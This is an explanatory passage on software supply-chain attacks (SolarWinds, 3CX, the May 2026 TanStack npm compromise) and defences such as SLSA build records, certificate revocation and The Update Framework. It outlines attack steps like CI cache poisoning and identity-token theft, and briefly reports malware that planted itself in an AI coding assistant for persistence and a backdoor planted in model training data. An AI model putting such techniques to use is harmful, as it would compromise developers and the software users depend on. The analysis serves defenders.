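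FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the attack. *Malicious update to SolarWinds’ Orion platform blamed for global hacks, including FireEye*, a news report circulated on the security mailing list BreachExchange, quotes the company's statement. FireEye had disclosed the intrusion into its own systems on 8 December and promised to share what it learned. Five days later it announced that it had found a worldwide campaign that used Orion updates.

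SolarWinds seems to have known nothing about the malicious code until a few days before it issued fixes. On 11 December the FBI telephoned its vice president of security architecture about an issue that the company would hear more about later. That evening the FBI faxed a request to preserve records to the company's general fax line. The Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, drawing on a report by New York's financial regulator, says that FireEye told SolarWinds about SUNBURST on 12 December and that SolarWinds issued fixes on 14 and 15 December.

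FireEye's researchers now attribute the attack to APT29, a hacking group linked to Russia.

### 18,000 downloads, fewer than 100 victims

Many accounts misuse SolarWinds' figure of 18,000 customers. Tenable's *Solorigate* quotes the company's filing of 14 December 2020 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which says that "fewer than 18,000" customers had an active installation containing the backdoor. SolarWinds later explained that it had taken the number from its download records, so the figure included customers who downloaded an infected version but never installed it. It also included customers who ran Orion on a server without internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact the attackers.

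SolarWinds estimated that the attackers went on to hack fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. If the figure of 18,000 downloads is right, that is fewer than one in 180.

The backdoor's design explains the gap. SUNBURST did nothing for 12 to 14 days after installation. It then checked that the computer belonged to an organisation's network and that certain antivirus and analysis programs were not running. These conditions formed the backdoor's trigger. A tester who installed the update on a spare computer and watched it for a week would have seen nothing unusual.

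Once the conditions were met, SUNBURST looked up an internet address that contained an encoded version of the victim's network name. The attackers could read the name and decide how to reply. One kind of reply sent the backdoor to a server that gave it further commands, and another switched it off for good. FireEye thinks the attackers used these replies to choose their targets.

SolarWinds based its estimate on a sample of the records such lookups leave. It had an interest in a low number, and a sample can miss victims. But the company says estimates from US government bodies and other researchers agree with its own.

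As in the ASUS attack, the update reached far more computers than the attackers were targeting. Customers who were not targets still had a backdoor on their servers and had to treat those servers as compromised until somebody had checked them.

### X_TRADER and the employee's computer

The attack on 3CX began with X_TRADER, a Trading Technologies program that banks and their clients used to trade futures. Trading Technologies retired it in April 2020. According to Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*, attackers signed a malicious version in November 2021 with Trading Technologies' certificate. They put it on the company's website, where it stayed until August 2022.

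By April 2023, nobody had established how the attackers obtained that signature. Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* raises the possibility that they used the build server at Trading Technologies, as other attackers had done at SolarWinds. If so, it is hard to see why nobody noticed the server building a product the company had retired 19 months earlier. They may instead have stolen the signing key.

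In February 2022, Google's threat researchers discovered that North Korean hackers had planted code on Trading Technologies' website to infect visitors. The researchers were apparently unaware that the site was also offering the malicious installer.

In 2022 a 3CX employee downloaded X_TRADER and installed it on a personal computer. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* reports the findings of Mandiant, the security company 3CX had hired. The installer had a valid signature from Trading Technologies but contained malware that gave the attackers full control of the computer. Mandiant believes the attackers used this malware to steal the employee's 3CX login details.

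Two days later the attackers logged in to 3CX through its virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach the company's internal network remotely. The login would have looked like the employee's own. 3CX could have made this step harder by accepting logins only from computers it managed. The attackers then collected more passwords and moved from machine to machine until they reached the servers that built the Windows and macOS versions of the desktop app.

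Mandiant attributes the attack with high confidence to a group connected to North Korea. In its report of 20 April 2023, which Krebs on Security quotes, Mandiant wrote that this was the first time it had seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another.

Trading Technologies rejected that description. A spokesperson told Zero Day that the company was not a supplier to 3CX and had no relationship with it. She said that X_TRADER was specialist software that required an account, that the company had told clients for 18 months that support would end, and that a 3CX employee had no logical reason to download it. Trading Technologies had learned of Mandiant's findings only on 11 April and said it had not had time to verify them.

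The objection is fair about the commercial relationship. 3CX did not buy or use X_TRADER, so a review of its suppliers would not have covered Trading Technologies. But the attackers only needed one person with access to 3CX to run a file, and a valid signature made the file look safe.

The spokesperson said that Trading Technologies had stopped hosting X_TRADER after early 2020, but the company later confirmed that the malicious version had been on its site from November 2021 to August 2022. It counted 97 people who had downloaded it. Symantec found the software at four other organisations, two in the energy sector and two in financial trading.

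Trading Technologies also said it had not used the certificate to sign any other product. If so, it had no evident need for the certificate after April 2020, yet the certificate remained valid until October 2022. When Zero Day reported the story in April 2023, nobody had revoked it.

### The signed 3CX app

3CX sells telephone software to more than 600,000 organisations. BleepingComputer's *Hackers compromise 3CX desktop app in a supply chain attack* (2023) examined a malicious copy of the Windows app and found a signature dated 3 March 2023, made with a legitimate certificate that 3CX had also used for older versions. Unlike the ASUS files, this copy had a timestamp.

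There is less public evidence about the 3CX build than about the SolarWinds build. 3CX has confirmed that the attackers compromised both build environments, but its account does not explain how they inserted the code. Zero Day describes the two servers as the machines that 3CX used for both compiling and signing. An intruder on those servers could have altered the app before 3CX signed it, or submitted a malicious file directly for signing.

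On 30 March 2023, 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, gave reporters the company's first explanation, which was that the attackers had put the code into one of the components the app was built on. NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, a government warning from the same day, repeats 3CX's statement that the problem lay in libraries bundled with the app. (A library is a file of ready-made code that a program loads when it needs it.) Two of the libraries were malicious, but Mandiant later traced the attack to 3CX's own build machines.

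The macOS version had also passed a check by Apple, which examines apps for malware before it "notarizes" them. Notarization is separate from the developer's signature. In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, the macOS security researcher Patrick Wardle points out that the 3CX installer had a valid signature and Apple's notarization. Galea told CyberScoop that 3CX had also scanned its code for malicious files before release and found nothing.

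### Extra data under a Microsoft signature

In the Windows app, the attackers also exploited a flaw in the signature check itself. A file that passes the check should be identical to the one the publisher signed, but Windows leaves part of the file out of the check, and the attackers hid code there.

The exception exists because Windows programs usually carry their signature inside the file. The publisher computes the hash before the signature exists, so the hash cannot cover the space where the signature will go. Windows leaves out the same space when it checks the file, so an attacker can add data there without changing the hash.

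The 3CX attackers did this to d3dcompiler_47.dll, a graphics library signed by Microsoft that came with the app. The security company Sophos describes the altered library as having malicious code appended to it. Trend Micro's *Information on Attacks Involving 3CX Desktop App* explains that when a user started the app, the app loaded another altered library, ffmpeg.dll, which read the hidden code from the graphics library and decrypted it. Windows still reported Microsoft's signature on the graphics library as valid.

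Microsoft disclosed the flaw, CVE-2013-3900, in December 2013, nearly ten years before the 3CX attack. It also provided a stricter check that rejects files with extra data in the area the signature doesn't cover, but the check is off unless an administrator turns it on.

The stricter check appears to have stayed off by default. GCVE's *WinVerifyTrust Signature Validation Vulnerability* (2013), a catalogue entry with updates from 2026, includes Microsoft's statement that it does not plan to make the check the default on supported versions of Windows. The entry lists Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 among the affected products. Microsoft wrote the statement when it republished the notice in January 2022 and could have changed its plans since, though the entry gives no sign of that.

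In the same month CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It told organisations to apply updates according to the vendor's instructions by 10 July 2022. But there is no update to apply, because the code for the stricter check has been part of Windows 10 and 11 from the start. An organisation that installs every Windows update remains exposed until somebody changes the setting.

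The stricter check would probably not have stopped the 3CX attack. 3CX had signed the app, and that signature was valid under either check. The attackers could also have stored their encrypted code in another file. But with the setting on, anyone who examined the graphics library would have seen an invalid Microsoft signature, which is a good reason to look more closely.

### A week of alerts at 3CX

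Security software detected the attack before 3CX did. SentinelOne, which sells software that monitors how programs behave, saw a jump in detections of the 3CX app starting on 22 March 2023. Its product stopped the malicious installers from running and quarantined them.

Some customers let the flagged app run again. *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023) describes the discussion on 3CX's own forum. On 22 March, a customer asked whether anyone else was getting the warnings, which included signs of code being injected into other programs. Several others were, but they soon decided that SentinelOne had made a mistake and created exceptions for the app. More customers reported the same warning over the following days.

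3CX's support staff joined the discussion on 28 March and advised customers to contact SentinelOne. One customer replied that 3CX should contact SentinelOne itself, as one provider to another. The support representative answered that there were hundreds if not thousands of antivirus products and that "it's not exactly our place to comment on it". CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Sophos announced the compromise the next day.

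Galea has given two slightly different accounts of how 3CX responded to the alerts. He told CyberScoop that false alarms about telephone apps were common and that "we didn't take it that seriously". In that account, 3CX uploaded the app to VirusTotal, where no antivirus product flagged it, and did nothing further. In an email to The Register, which appears in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he denied that 3CX had ignored the alerts and said it had repeated the test a few days later with the same result.

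Repeating the test added little because VirusTotal mostly runs scanners that look for known malicious patterns in a file, while SentinelOne had reacted to what the app did when it ran. Such scanners can miss new, encrypted malware, so a clean result didn't contradict SentinelOne's warning. Antivirus products may also have been less likely to flag the app because it had a valid signature. Kim and colleagues had found a similar effect in their tests with copied signatures.

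It is less clear how far the signature influenced the customers. Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* suggests that they made exceptions for the app because it was signed and came from a manufacturer they trusted. The forum posts that Goodin quotes do not mention the signature, though one customer who had made an exception wrote of disliking "defaulting to trust" when supply-chain attacks were so common. The customers plainly trusted 3CX, and a valid signature would have given them no reason to stop.

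The malware's delay may also have made the warnings look like false alarms. Huntress' *3CX VoIP Software Compromise Supply Chain Threats* reports that the hidden code waited seven days before contacting the attackers. A customer who made an exception on 22 March and watched the network for suspicious traffic could have gone a week without seeing any.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the computers affected. Galea thought hundreds of thousands of customers had probably downloaded the infected update, but Mandiant did not know the number. The attackers sent further malware to only a small share of those affected. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* says the attackers concentrated on the defence and cryptocurrency sectors.

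The 3CX attack came to light 26 days after the company signed the malicious file that BleepingComputer examined, compared with nearly nine months for SolarWinds. Software that monitored the 3CX app's behaviour flagged it a week before the public announcement. Customers who left SentinelOne's quarantine in place would have kept the malicious app from running during that week.

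## Signed build records and the TanStack attack of May 2026

SolarWinds customers could check that the company had signed an Orion update, but not which source code it came from or how SolarWinds had built it. After the SolarWinds attack, security engineers promoted signed build records as a remedy. To create a record, the service that builds a program writes a statement naming the source, the build procedure and the hash of the finished file, then signs it. Users can reject a file if its record is missing or names the wrong source.

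TanStack already issued such records for its packages, and the 84 malicious versions that attackers published on 11 May 2026 had valid ones too.

### How a build job signs its record

Build records commonly use in-toto, a format for signed statements about software. Each statement identifies one or more files by hash and makes a claim about them. In a build record, the claim describes the build. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces the record for one malicious TanStack package. The record lists TanStack's source repository, the main branch, the project's release procedure, a GitHub-hosted machine and the run that produced the package.

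Sigstore is a service that lets a build job sign a record with a key it uses only briefly:

1. GitHub issues the job an identity token, a short-lived signed message stating which project and procedure the job belongs to.
2. The job creates a temporary signing key and sends the matching public key to Sigstore with the token.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the key to the job. It also keeps a public log of signatures.
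4. The job signs the record and discards the key.

This leaves no permanent key to steal, but anyone who gets the token while it is valid can obtain a certificate in the job's name.

The same kind of token can replace a publishing password. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, made this method generally available in July 2025 as Trusted Publishing. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains that a maintainer tells npm which repository and procedure may publish a package. npm then exchanges the job's token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

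Maintainers had relied on tokens that could last indefinitely, and anyone who stole one could publish from any computer. The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (February 2026) predicted that universal use of short-lived tokens would "almost completely erase" the problem of supply-chain attacks. TanStack had already switched to them. According to CybelAngel, TanStack had no long-lived publishing token to steal, and all its maintainers used two-factor login.

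### The SLSA levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard that grades how much protection a build process offers. Version 1.2 of the specification has separate tracks for the build and the source code. On the build track, Level 1 requires only that a record of the build exists. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build, and a signature shows that the record came from that service.

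Level 3 adds isolation, which means the service must prevent one build from interfering with another and keep its signing keys out of reach of the code it is building. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the standard, says users at Level 2 have to trust every developer who can influence the build, while users at Level 3 trust the service that runs it.

### What a user checks, and what that would have caught

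A user who wants to rely on a build record has three things to check:

- The hash in the record matches the file.
- The signature on the record is valid and belongs to the expected build service.
- The source repository, branch and build procedure are the ones the project uses for its releases.

The last check requires the user to know in advance what the record should contain. The user must also refuse files that have no record, because otherwise an attacker can leave the record out.

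Build records could have exposed some of the earlier attacks, if the vendors had issued them and customers' computers had insisted on them:

| Attack | Build record the malicious file would probably have had |
|---|---|
| Stuxnet | None from Realtek or JMicron, since neither company built the drivers |
| ASUS Live Update | None, because the attackers altered a finished program and so changed its hash |
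| SolarWinds Orion | A valid record naming the right repository and build server |
| 3CX | A valid record if the attackers altered the app during the build, or none if they submitted a finished file for signing |

SUNSPOT changed the Orion code only during the build, so a record made by the same server would have listed the clean repository alongside the hash of the infected program. A Level 3 service would have stopped one build from leaving behind a tool like SUNSPOT to alter the next, but it would offer less protection against intruders who controlled the service itself.

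Signed build records work best against an attacker who can publish files but cannot run the project's own build. SLSA gives the example of somebody who registers an impostor package. That person cannot produce a record showing that the package was built from the genuine project's repository.

### From a proposed change to the release job

The TanStack attackers got their code into the project's own release job. TanStack's *Postmortem*, which Tanner Linsley published on the day of the attack, describes the three steps they took.

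TanStack's source code is public, and anyone can propose a change to it. GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval before running automated jobs on a newcomer's proposal. But one of TanStack's jobs, which measured how a change would affect the size of its packages, used a setting that bypassed the approval. On the morning of 11 May the attackers proposed a change, and the job built their code, which meant running it.

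The attackers' code then altered a shared cache, which stores components that a job has already downloaded so that later jobs can reuse them. GitHub let the size-measuring job and the release job use the same cache, even though the first handled code from strangers and the second published packages. The attackers saved a set of altered components under the label that the release job would look for. Two minutes later, and 42 minutes after opening the proposal, they removed their changes from it and closed it, but the altered cache remained.

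TanStack's developers had tried to limit the size-measuring job by giving it read-only permission. That setting did not stop the job from writing to the cache, because GitHub uses a separate internal credential to save the cache. The security researcher Adnan Khan had documented this kind of attack in 2024. When TanStack published its account, it still planned to confirm from the logs that the job had used the caching tool as described.

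Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the altered components and ran them during the build. It had permission to request an identity token, which it needed to publish. The malicious code read the token from the computer's memory and used it to log in to npm as TanStack's release job.

The attackers needed all three weaknesses. Without the altered cache, code from a stranger's proposal would not have reached the release job, and without the token it could not have published anything from there. To read the token from memory, they reused a published tool that other attackers had used in March 2025.

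### Who published the packages

Accounts differ on whether TanStack's normal release step or the attackers' code published the malicious versions. Kurmi writes that the attackers published through the project's own release pipeline, which could mean the normal step. TanStack writes that its publishing procedure "was not compromised", which could mean that the attackers acted outside it.

The attackers' code sent the packages to npm from inside TanStack's release jobs while the jobs were still running. TanStack's tests failed on both runs that day, so GitHub skipped the normal publishing step. Kurmi's analysis confirms that GitHub skipped the step. He also found a large file in the packages that TanStack's normal packaging settings would have left out.

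TanStack's statement is right in a narrow sense. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in a database of security advisories, states more precisely that the attackers did not modify the publishing procedure. However, they ran their own code in the job that carried it out.

Requiring a person to approve the normal publishing step would not have stopped the malicious code, because it never used that step. TanStack noted that npm did not require a review of each publication, so any code running in the job could obtain permission to publish. A review at npm itself would have covered packages sent from anywhere in the job.

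### Discovery within half an hour

Outside researchers found the attack. In its summary, TanStack credits Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for build systems, with detecting it within 20 minutes. In its timeline, TanStack instead credits a researcher with the username carlini, who posted a detailed public report at about 19:50 UTC. The attackers had published the first set of packages at 19:20 and the second at 19:26, about 24 minutes before that report. Kurmi and carlini may have found the malware independently.

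TanStack had no alert of its own for unexpected releases. It considered itself lucky that the malware broke the tests. If the tests had passed, the normal publishing step would have run too. TanStack thought a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

The speed did not protect everyone who had already installed a malicious version. The malware ran during installation and collected passwords and access tokens for cloud services, GitHub and npm. It then looked for other packages that the victim could publish and released infected versions of them. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. In its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company reported that the incident was limited to its GitHub environment and had not reached customers' production systems. It hired Mandiant for an independent audit.

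### AI developers' packages in the wider campaign

The TanStack attack was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket traced the campaign to 29 April 2026 and suspected a group known as TeamPCP.

Researchers counted the affected packages in different ways. Silva, in *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, found 373 malicious versions under 169 package names on npm. Mend's *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* reports 403 versions of 172 packages over 11 and 12 May, but its count also includes PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.

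The campaign reached the AI developers Mistral AI, a French company that builds language models, and Guardrails AI, which makes tools for checking what models produce (The Hacker News, 2026). Kurmi lists four affected Mistral packages, three on npm and one on PyPI, and one Guardrails package on PyPI.

The Mistral packages are libraries for sending requests to Mistral's models. They do not contain model weights, and none of these accounts reports that the attackers altered any. But if a developer installed one of the malicious versions, the attackers could still have stolen credentials for a system that stores or releases weights. The malware also searched for AI tools' credentials and added itself to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so that it could keep running after a restart.

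### Whether the build met Level 3

Kurmi wrote that the malicious packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 records, and Tenable's *Mini Shai-Hulud* repeated the claim. The SLSA project accepts that the signatures were valid but says that npm's built-in records reach only Level 2.

According to SLSA, the attack violated three Level 3 requirements. One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses. A build must not have access to the build service's secrets, such as the key that signs build records. A build must not be able to affect the environment of a later one.

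The project has an interest in defending its standard, but TanStack's account supports its position. A job that handled a stranger's code altered the cache used by the release job, which Level 3 expressly forbids. That alone makes the Level 3 claim wrong. The argument about secrets is less clear-cut, because GitHub intends release jobs to request identity tokens.

Vectra AI's *Shai-Hulud Part 2* argues instead that the attack bypassed a design assumption and did not compromise the build system. The attackers did not have to break into GitHub's or Sigstore's systems, but a build service can work as designed and still lack the isolation that Level 3 requires.

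### Testing SLSA's defence of its records

SLSA argues that a build record is evidence of what happened during a build, and that users need their own rules for deciding whether to accept the result. In its view, the TanStack records were accurate. They named the correct repository, procedure and build service, but the build was not what TanStack had intended.

SLSA describes build records as what the build service observed, but Kurmi found that the malware contained code to write in-toto statements and get them signed with the stolen identity. The packages did come from a run of TanStack's release job, but a reader of the record would also have wrongly concluded that TanStack's release procedure had produced them. The malware had added its own file to the packages and sent them to npm.

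Stricter checks by users would not have helped much. SLSA concedes that a user who required packages to come from the expected build service would still have accepted these. It suggests watching for packages published during failed runs, since both TanStack runs failed. This would have worked on 11 May, but only because the malware broke the tests.

Moving to Level 3 would have done more. If the release job had been unable to load a cache altered by another job, the attackers would have needed a different way in. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by running their build through a shared procedure instead of writing their own. SLSA acknowledges that users then have to trust whoever controls that procedure.

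Level 3 also does not show that the source code is safe. A service can build a malicious program from a malicious source file and issue an accurate record. SLSA's source track addresses part of this gap by recording how each change entered the repository, including whether the project required a review. The track cannot directly prevent a producer from writing harmful code on purpose, a limit described in SLSA's list of threats. Likewise, a record for an AI model could correctly name training data in which somebody had planted a backdoor.

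### Later attacks with valid records

On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a library with about 127 million downloads a week. SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* says the attacker added malicious code directly to the main branch and issued a release with a valid build record. Within hours the malware had spread to more than 1,280 packages, mainly through automated build machines that held publishing tokens.

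The keyv attacker's code was in the project's real repository, so the attacker did not need to alter a cache or steal a token from a running job, and the build record would have been accurate at Level 3 too. A user who also required proof that a second person had reviewed the change might have rejected the release. Few users could apply that rule unless the projects they depend on required such reviews and published the evidence.

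Later that month, attackers published ten malicious versions of another npm package, all with valid records, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported that the security company CloudSEK had linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to another compromised npm package with a valid record.

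In October, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in Trusted Publishing itself. npm identified a project's repository by name, so if a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, somebody else could sometimes register the old name and publish the package from there. Help Net Security reports that Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages and carried out the attack on one of its own packages.

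A package published this way would have a valid build record naming the attacker's repository. That might alert a user who knew the project had moved. If the maintainer had instead deleted the repository, the record would show the name the user expected. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm had not checked that number.

GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. The first successful publication now ties a package to the permanent identity of its repository, and permissions that maintainers have not yet used expire after 48 hours. GitHub did not say whether the change covers packages published before it. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

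## Withdrawing trust after a malicious release

A publisher that discovers malicious code in a release can take the file off its servers within minutes, but copies already downloaded still pass the signature check. The publisher can ask the certificate authority to revoke the signing certificate, but that helps only if devices receive notice of the revocation and enforce it.

### How a revocation reaches a device

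Certificate authorities announce revocations in two ways. One is a revocation list, a signed file of revoked certificates' serial numbers that devices download from time to time. The other is an online service that devices can query about a single certificate. Each certificate normally contains the address of the list, the service or both.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, tested revocation checking for Windows software using 145,582 code-signing certificates. They found 788 certificates that gave no address for either a revocation list or an online status service, so no device could have checked whether they had been revoked. Thirteen of the 215 revocation lists and 15 of the 131 online services were at times hard to reach. Nineteen certificates appeared on a revocation list while the online service still showed them as valid.

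The industry's rules say that a device that cannot check whether a certificate has been revoked should treat the file as unsigned. Some systems accept the certificate unless they receive notice that it has been revoked, a policy known as soft-fail. Soft-fail keeps software running when a certificate authority's server breaks down, but it also lets an attacker who can block the connection keep the device from receiving that notice. An offline device that uses soft-fail will accept any revoked certificate if it has no record of the revocation.

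Revocation also starts late. Authorities took an average of 171.4 days to revoke a compromised certificate after malware signed with it appeared. The rules at the time required them to begin investigating a report within 24 hours and to revoke within seven days, unless the owner had good reason for a delay. Either most of the abuse went unreported for months, or the authorities were missing their deadlines. Kim and colleagues estimated that even a large antivirus company could see only about 36.5% of the compromised certificates in use.

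Many abused certificates are never revoked. In their 2026 study, Zhao and colleagues found that 11,797 certificates from recognised authorities had been used to sign malware. The authorities had revoked 2,072 of them (17.56%).

### Files signed before the revocation date

Revoking a certificate can disable every legitimate program signed with it. To limit this, the certificate authority gives each revocation an effective date. A file with a trusted timestamp from before that date stays valid, and a file signed later fails verification.

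Suppose an authority issues a certificate in January, a thief uses it to sign malware in March, and the owner finds out in June. If the authority dates the revocation to June, the March malware still passes verification. If it dates the revocation to January, the malware fails, but so does everything the owner has signed with that certificate. The best date is just before the first malicious signature, but the owner may not know when that was.

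Certificate authorities often set the effective date of a revocation too late. Zhao and colleagues checked 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malicious files. For 322 of them, the effective date was later than the earliest known abuse, which left the signatures on 2,792 malicious files valid. The authorities had revoked 941 of the certificates from their first day.

The study also describes "ghost certificates", which an authority can no longer revoke. An authority signs its revocation lists using its own certificate. When that certificate expires, some authorities must destroy the key used to sign the lists. Malware that a thief timestamped earlier can remain valid after that. When the researchers reported one abused certificate, a major authority confirmed that this problem prevented it from revoking the certificate. Of 9,725 abused certificates that authorities had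 not revoked, 3,789 met the conditions for the problem. The problem is likely to matter most for equipment that stays in service longer than the authority's own certificate lasts.

### What happened to the certificates

The certificate withdrawals in these cases took between two days and several months from the time somebody reported the attack.

| Certificate | Malicious file signed | Attack reported | Certificate withdrawn |
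|---|---|---|---|
| Realtek | 25 January 2010 | 17 June 2010 | Revoked 16 July 2010, 172 days after signing |
| JMicron | Probably 14–17 July 2010 | 17 July 2010 | Revoked 22 July 2010 |
| ASUS (two certificates) | From about June 2018 | 31 January 2019, to ASUS | Kaspersky was still calling for revocation in April 2019 |
| SolarWinds | 24 March 2020 | 13 December 2020 | Revoked 8 March 2021, 349 days after signing |
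| 3CX | 3 March 2023 | 29 March 2023 | Google had blocked it by 31 March 2023 |

Revoking the Realtek and JMicron certificates did not disable Stuxnet. Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, which Kaspersky published just after the second revocation, warned readers that "the driver will still load without any warning". The revocation would only stop the attackers from using the certificate for new malware. (Strictly, they could still make signatures, but a device that checked for revocation would reject the files.)

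The same post reassured owners of Realtek and JMicron hardware that their existing drivers would keep working. According to Securelist's *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 4*, Kaspersky knew of 124 programs signed with the JMicron certificate, all of them clean. Windows treated Stuxnet's drivers the same way as these legitimate programs. Backdating the revocation might not have helped either, since the drivers could probably have loaded without signatures.

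Kaspersky said the two ASUS certificates were very hard to revoke because ASUS had signed 3,000 or more legitimate files with them. The malicious files had no timestamps, which could have made revocation easier. A device has no proof that a file without a timestamp predates the revocation, so even a revocation dated 2019 should have invalidated all the malicious copies. Legitimate files with earlier timestamps would have stayed valid. But ASUS kept using one of the certificates after the warning, and each new release added to the number of programs it would have to replace.

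Revoking a certificate also does not repair the environment where the software is built. In Kaspersky's investigation of the video-game companies, one company's certificate for an infected game had already been revoked. A second company then took over the game, and Kaspersky found at least three more malicious copies signed with the second company's certificate. Kaspersky suspected that the game's build environment was poorly maintained.

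SolarWinds had also signed other products with the certificate it used for the infected Orion updates. A SolarWinds support notice (2021) lists a dozen of them and 11 free tools, none known to contain the backdoor. The company rebuilt and re-signed them all, and customers had to install the new copies. One product was undergoing a Common Criteria security evaluation in Singapore, and SolarWinds had to replace the version under evaluation with a re-signed one. The work took time, and the company obtained an extension before the revocation took effect, according to N-able's *Digital Certificate Revocation Date Change* (2020), a notice for SolarWinds' products for IT service providers.

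SolarWinds expected the revocation to block new installations, because Windows would check the revocation list during setup. Copies already installed might show no immediate effect, except in highly secure environments and on computers whose antivirus software rejected revoked certificates, where the products might stop working. The revocation therefore did the least for customers who already had the backdoor.

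In the 3CX case, a browser maker and antivirus companies were the first to withdraw trust from the company's certificate. Google invalidated the certificate, and Chrome then refused to download files signed with it. 3CX reported that this blocked both the infected installers and the replacements it had issued the previous afternoon. Cybersecurity Dive reported that several antivirus companies were also blocking software that used the certificate. 3CX had to make another set of installers with a new certificate. It is unclear whether the authority that issued the old certificate also revoked it.

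After the TanStack attack, OpenAI deliberately delayed revoking its signing certificates. The malware reached two employees' computers and copied a limited amount of credential material from source code repositories, some of which contained signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), dated 13 May, set full revocation for 12 June because revoking the certificates immediately might have caused macOS to block new downloads and first launches of existing OpenAI apps. In the meantime, the company arranged to stop Apple's notarization of any new app signed with the old certificate. macOS would block a fake app without notarization by default, although a user could override the block. OpenAI had found no malware signed with its certificates and said it would revoke them sooner if it did.

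It was the company's second replacement in two months. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) had told Mac users in April to update by 8 May. A user later complained on Apple's developer forum, in *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, that macOS had moved OpenAI's programming app to the bin. An Apple engineer replied with a link to the April notice. This is one person's account, but it shows how a revocation can look to someone who missed the warning.

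### Separate keys and expiring lists

Revocation was so disruptive for SolarWinds and ASUS partly because each company used one certificate for many products. The Update Framework (TUF) divides the approval of updates among several keys. It grew out of Thandy, an updater for the Tor anonymity network. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes the design.

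Two break-ins in 2008 showed why software publishers need a secure way to withdraw trust. Intruders reached the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of Linux, and may have been able to obtain the signing key. Fedora sent users a replacement key in a package signed with the old one, so anyone who had stolen the old key could have sent their own replacement. At Red Hat, another Linux publisher, an attacker got malicious versions of a widely used program signed, apparently without copying the key. Red Hat had no secure way to make its customers' computers stop trusting those versions.

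In TUF, a device downloads several small signed files, called metadata, before it accepts an update. A different role signs each one:

| Role | What it signs | What a thief could do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that devices should accept for every role | Replace all the other keys and send malicious updates |
| Targets | The list of approved updates, with their hashes | Nothing immediately |
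| Release | The list of current metadata files | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | A frequent notice of the newest release list | Hide new updates for a limited time |

To send a malicious update without the root keys, a thief needs the keys of all three other roles. The root keys can stay offline because the publisher rarely uses them. If someone steals one of the other keys, the publisher signs a new root list without it, and devices stop accepting that key when they receive the list. The root and targets roles can each require several signatures.

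An attacker may try to keep a device from learning of a new update or a withdrawn key by repeating old answers to its requests, which is called a freeze attack. TUF gives every metadata file an expiry date, so the device eventually rejects the old answers. Samuel and colleagues call this implicit revocation, because trust ends without anyone sending a notice. None of the update systems they surveyed offered or encouraged a way to prove with signed files that its information was recent.

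Each metadata file's expiry date depends on its role. The timestamp file should expire quickly, but if the update servers synchronise only once a day, it has to last at least one or two days. Root metadata might last several years, because devices switched off for a long time need a list they can still trust, and frequent signing would expose the most important keys. An attacker who can turn back a device's clock may be able to make expired files look current.

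TUF would not have kept the backdoor out of Orion. Its designers assumed that the publisher's development processes were secure, and SolarWinds would have signed the infected updates with all the proper keys. TUF would have made it easier to withdraw them. But it only retrieves updates and leaves installation to other software, so its expiry dates do not by themselves stop a program already on the device from running. To stop using a bad release, a device also needs to check the file when loading it.

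### Blocking old versions and returning to a good one

After a publisher withdraws a bad release, returning to the previous version may be the quickest remedy. But secure devices often refuse older versions, to stop attackers from reinstalling one with a known weakness. Mathewson (2009) calls such a reinstallation a rollback attack and describes Thandy as immune to it.

TUF compares each metadata file with the last one the device accepted and rejects anything older. This rule applies to the list of approved updates, so a new list can name an old update. Suppose version 8 turns out to be malicious and version 7 was sound. The publisher can sign a new list that names version 7, and the device can accept it because the list is newer than the one that named version 8. The device would still reject the original list for version 7 if an attacker replayed it.

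This works only if the installer on the device follows the list. Some devices also read a version number inside the signed file and refuse any number lower than the current one. For those devices, the publisher must repackage the old code as version 9 and sign it. This takes longer, and the publisher must be sure its build machines are clean.

A device could also keep version 7 in storage and switch back by itself, without a connection. Anyone who could trigger the switch could bring back any weaknesses that version 8 had fixed. The publisher can reduce this danger by naming in advance which version the device may return to, and withdrawing that permission if the version turns out to have a serious flaw.

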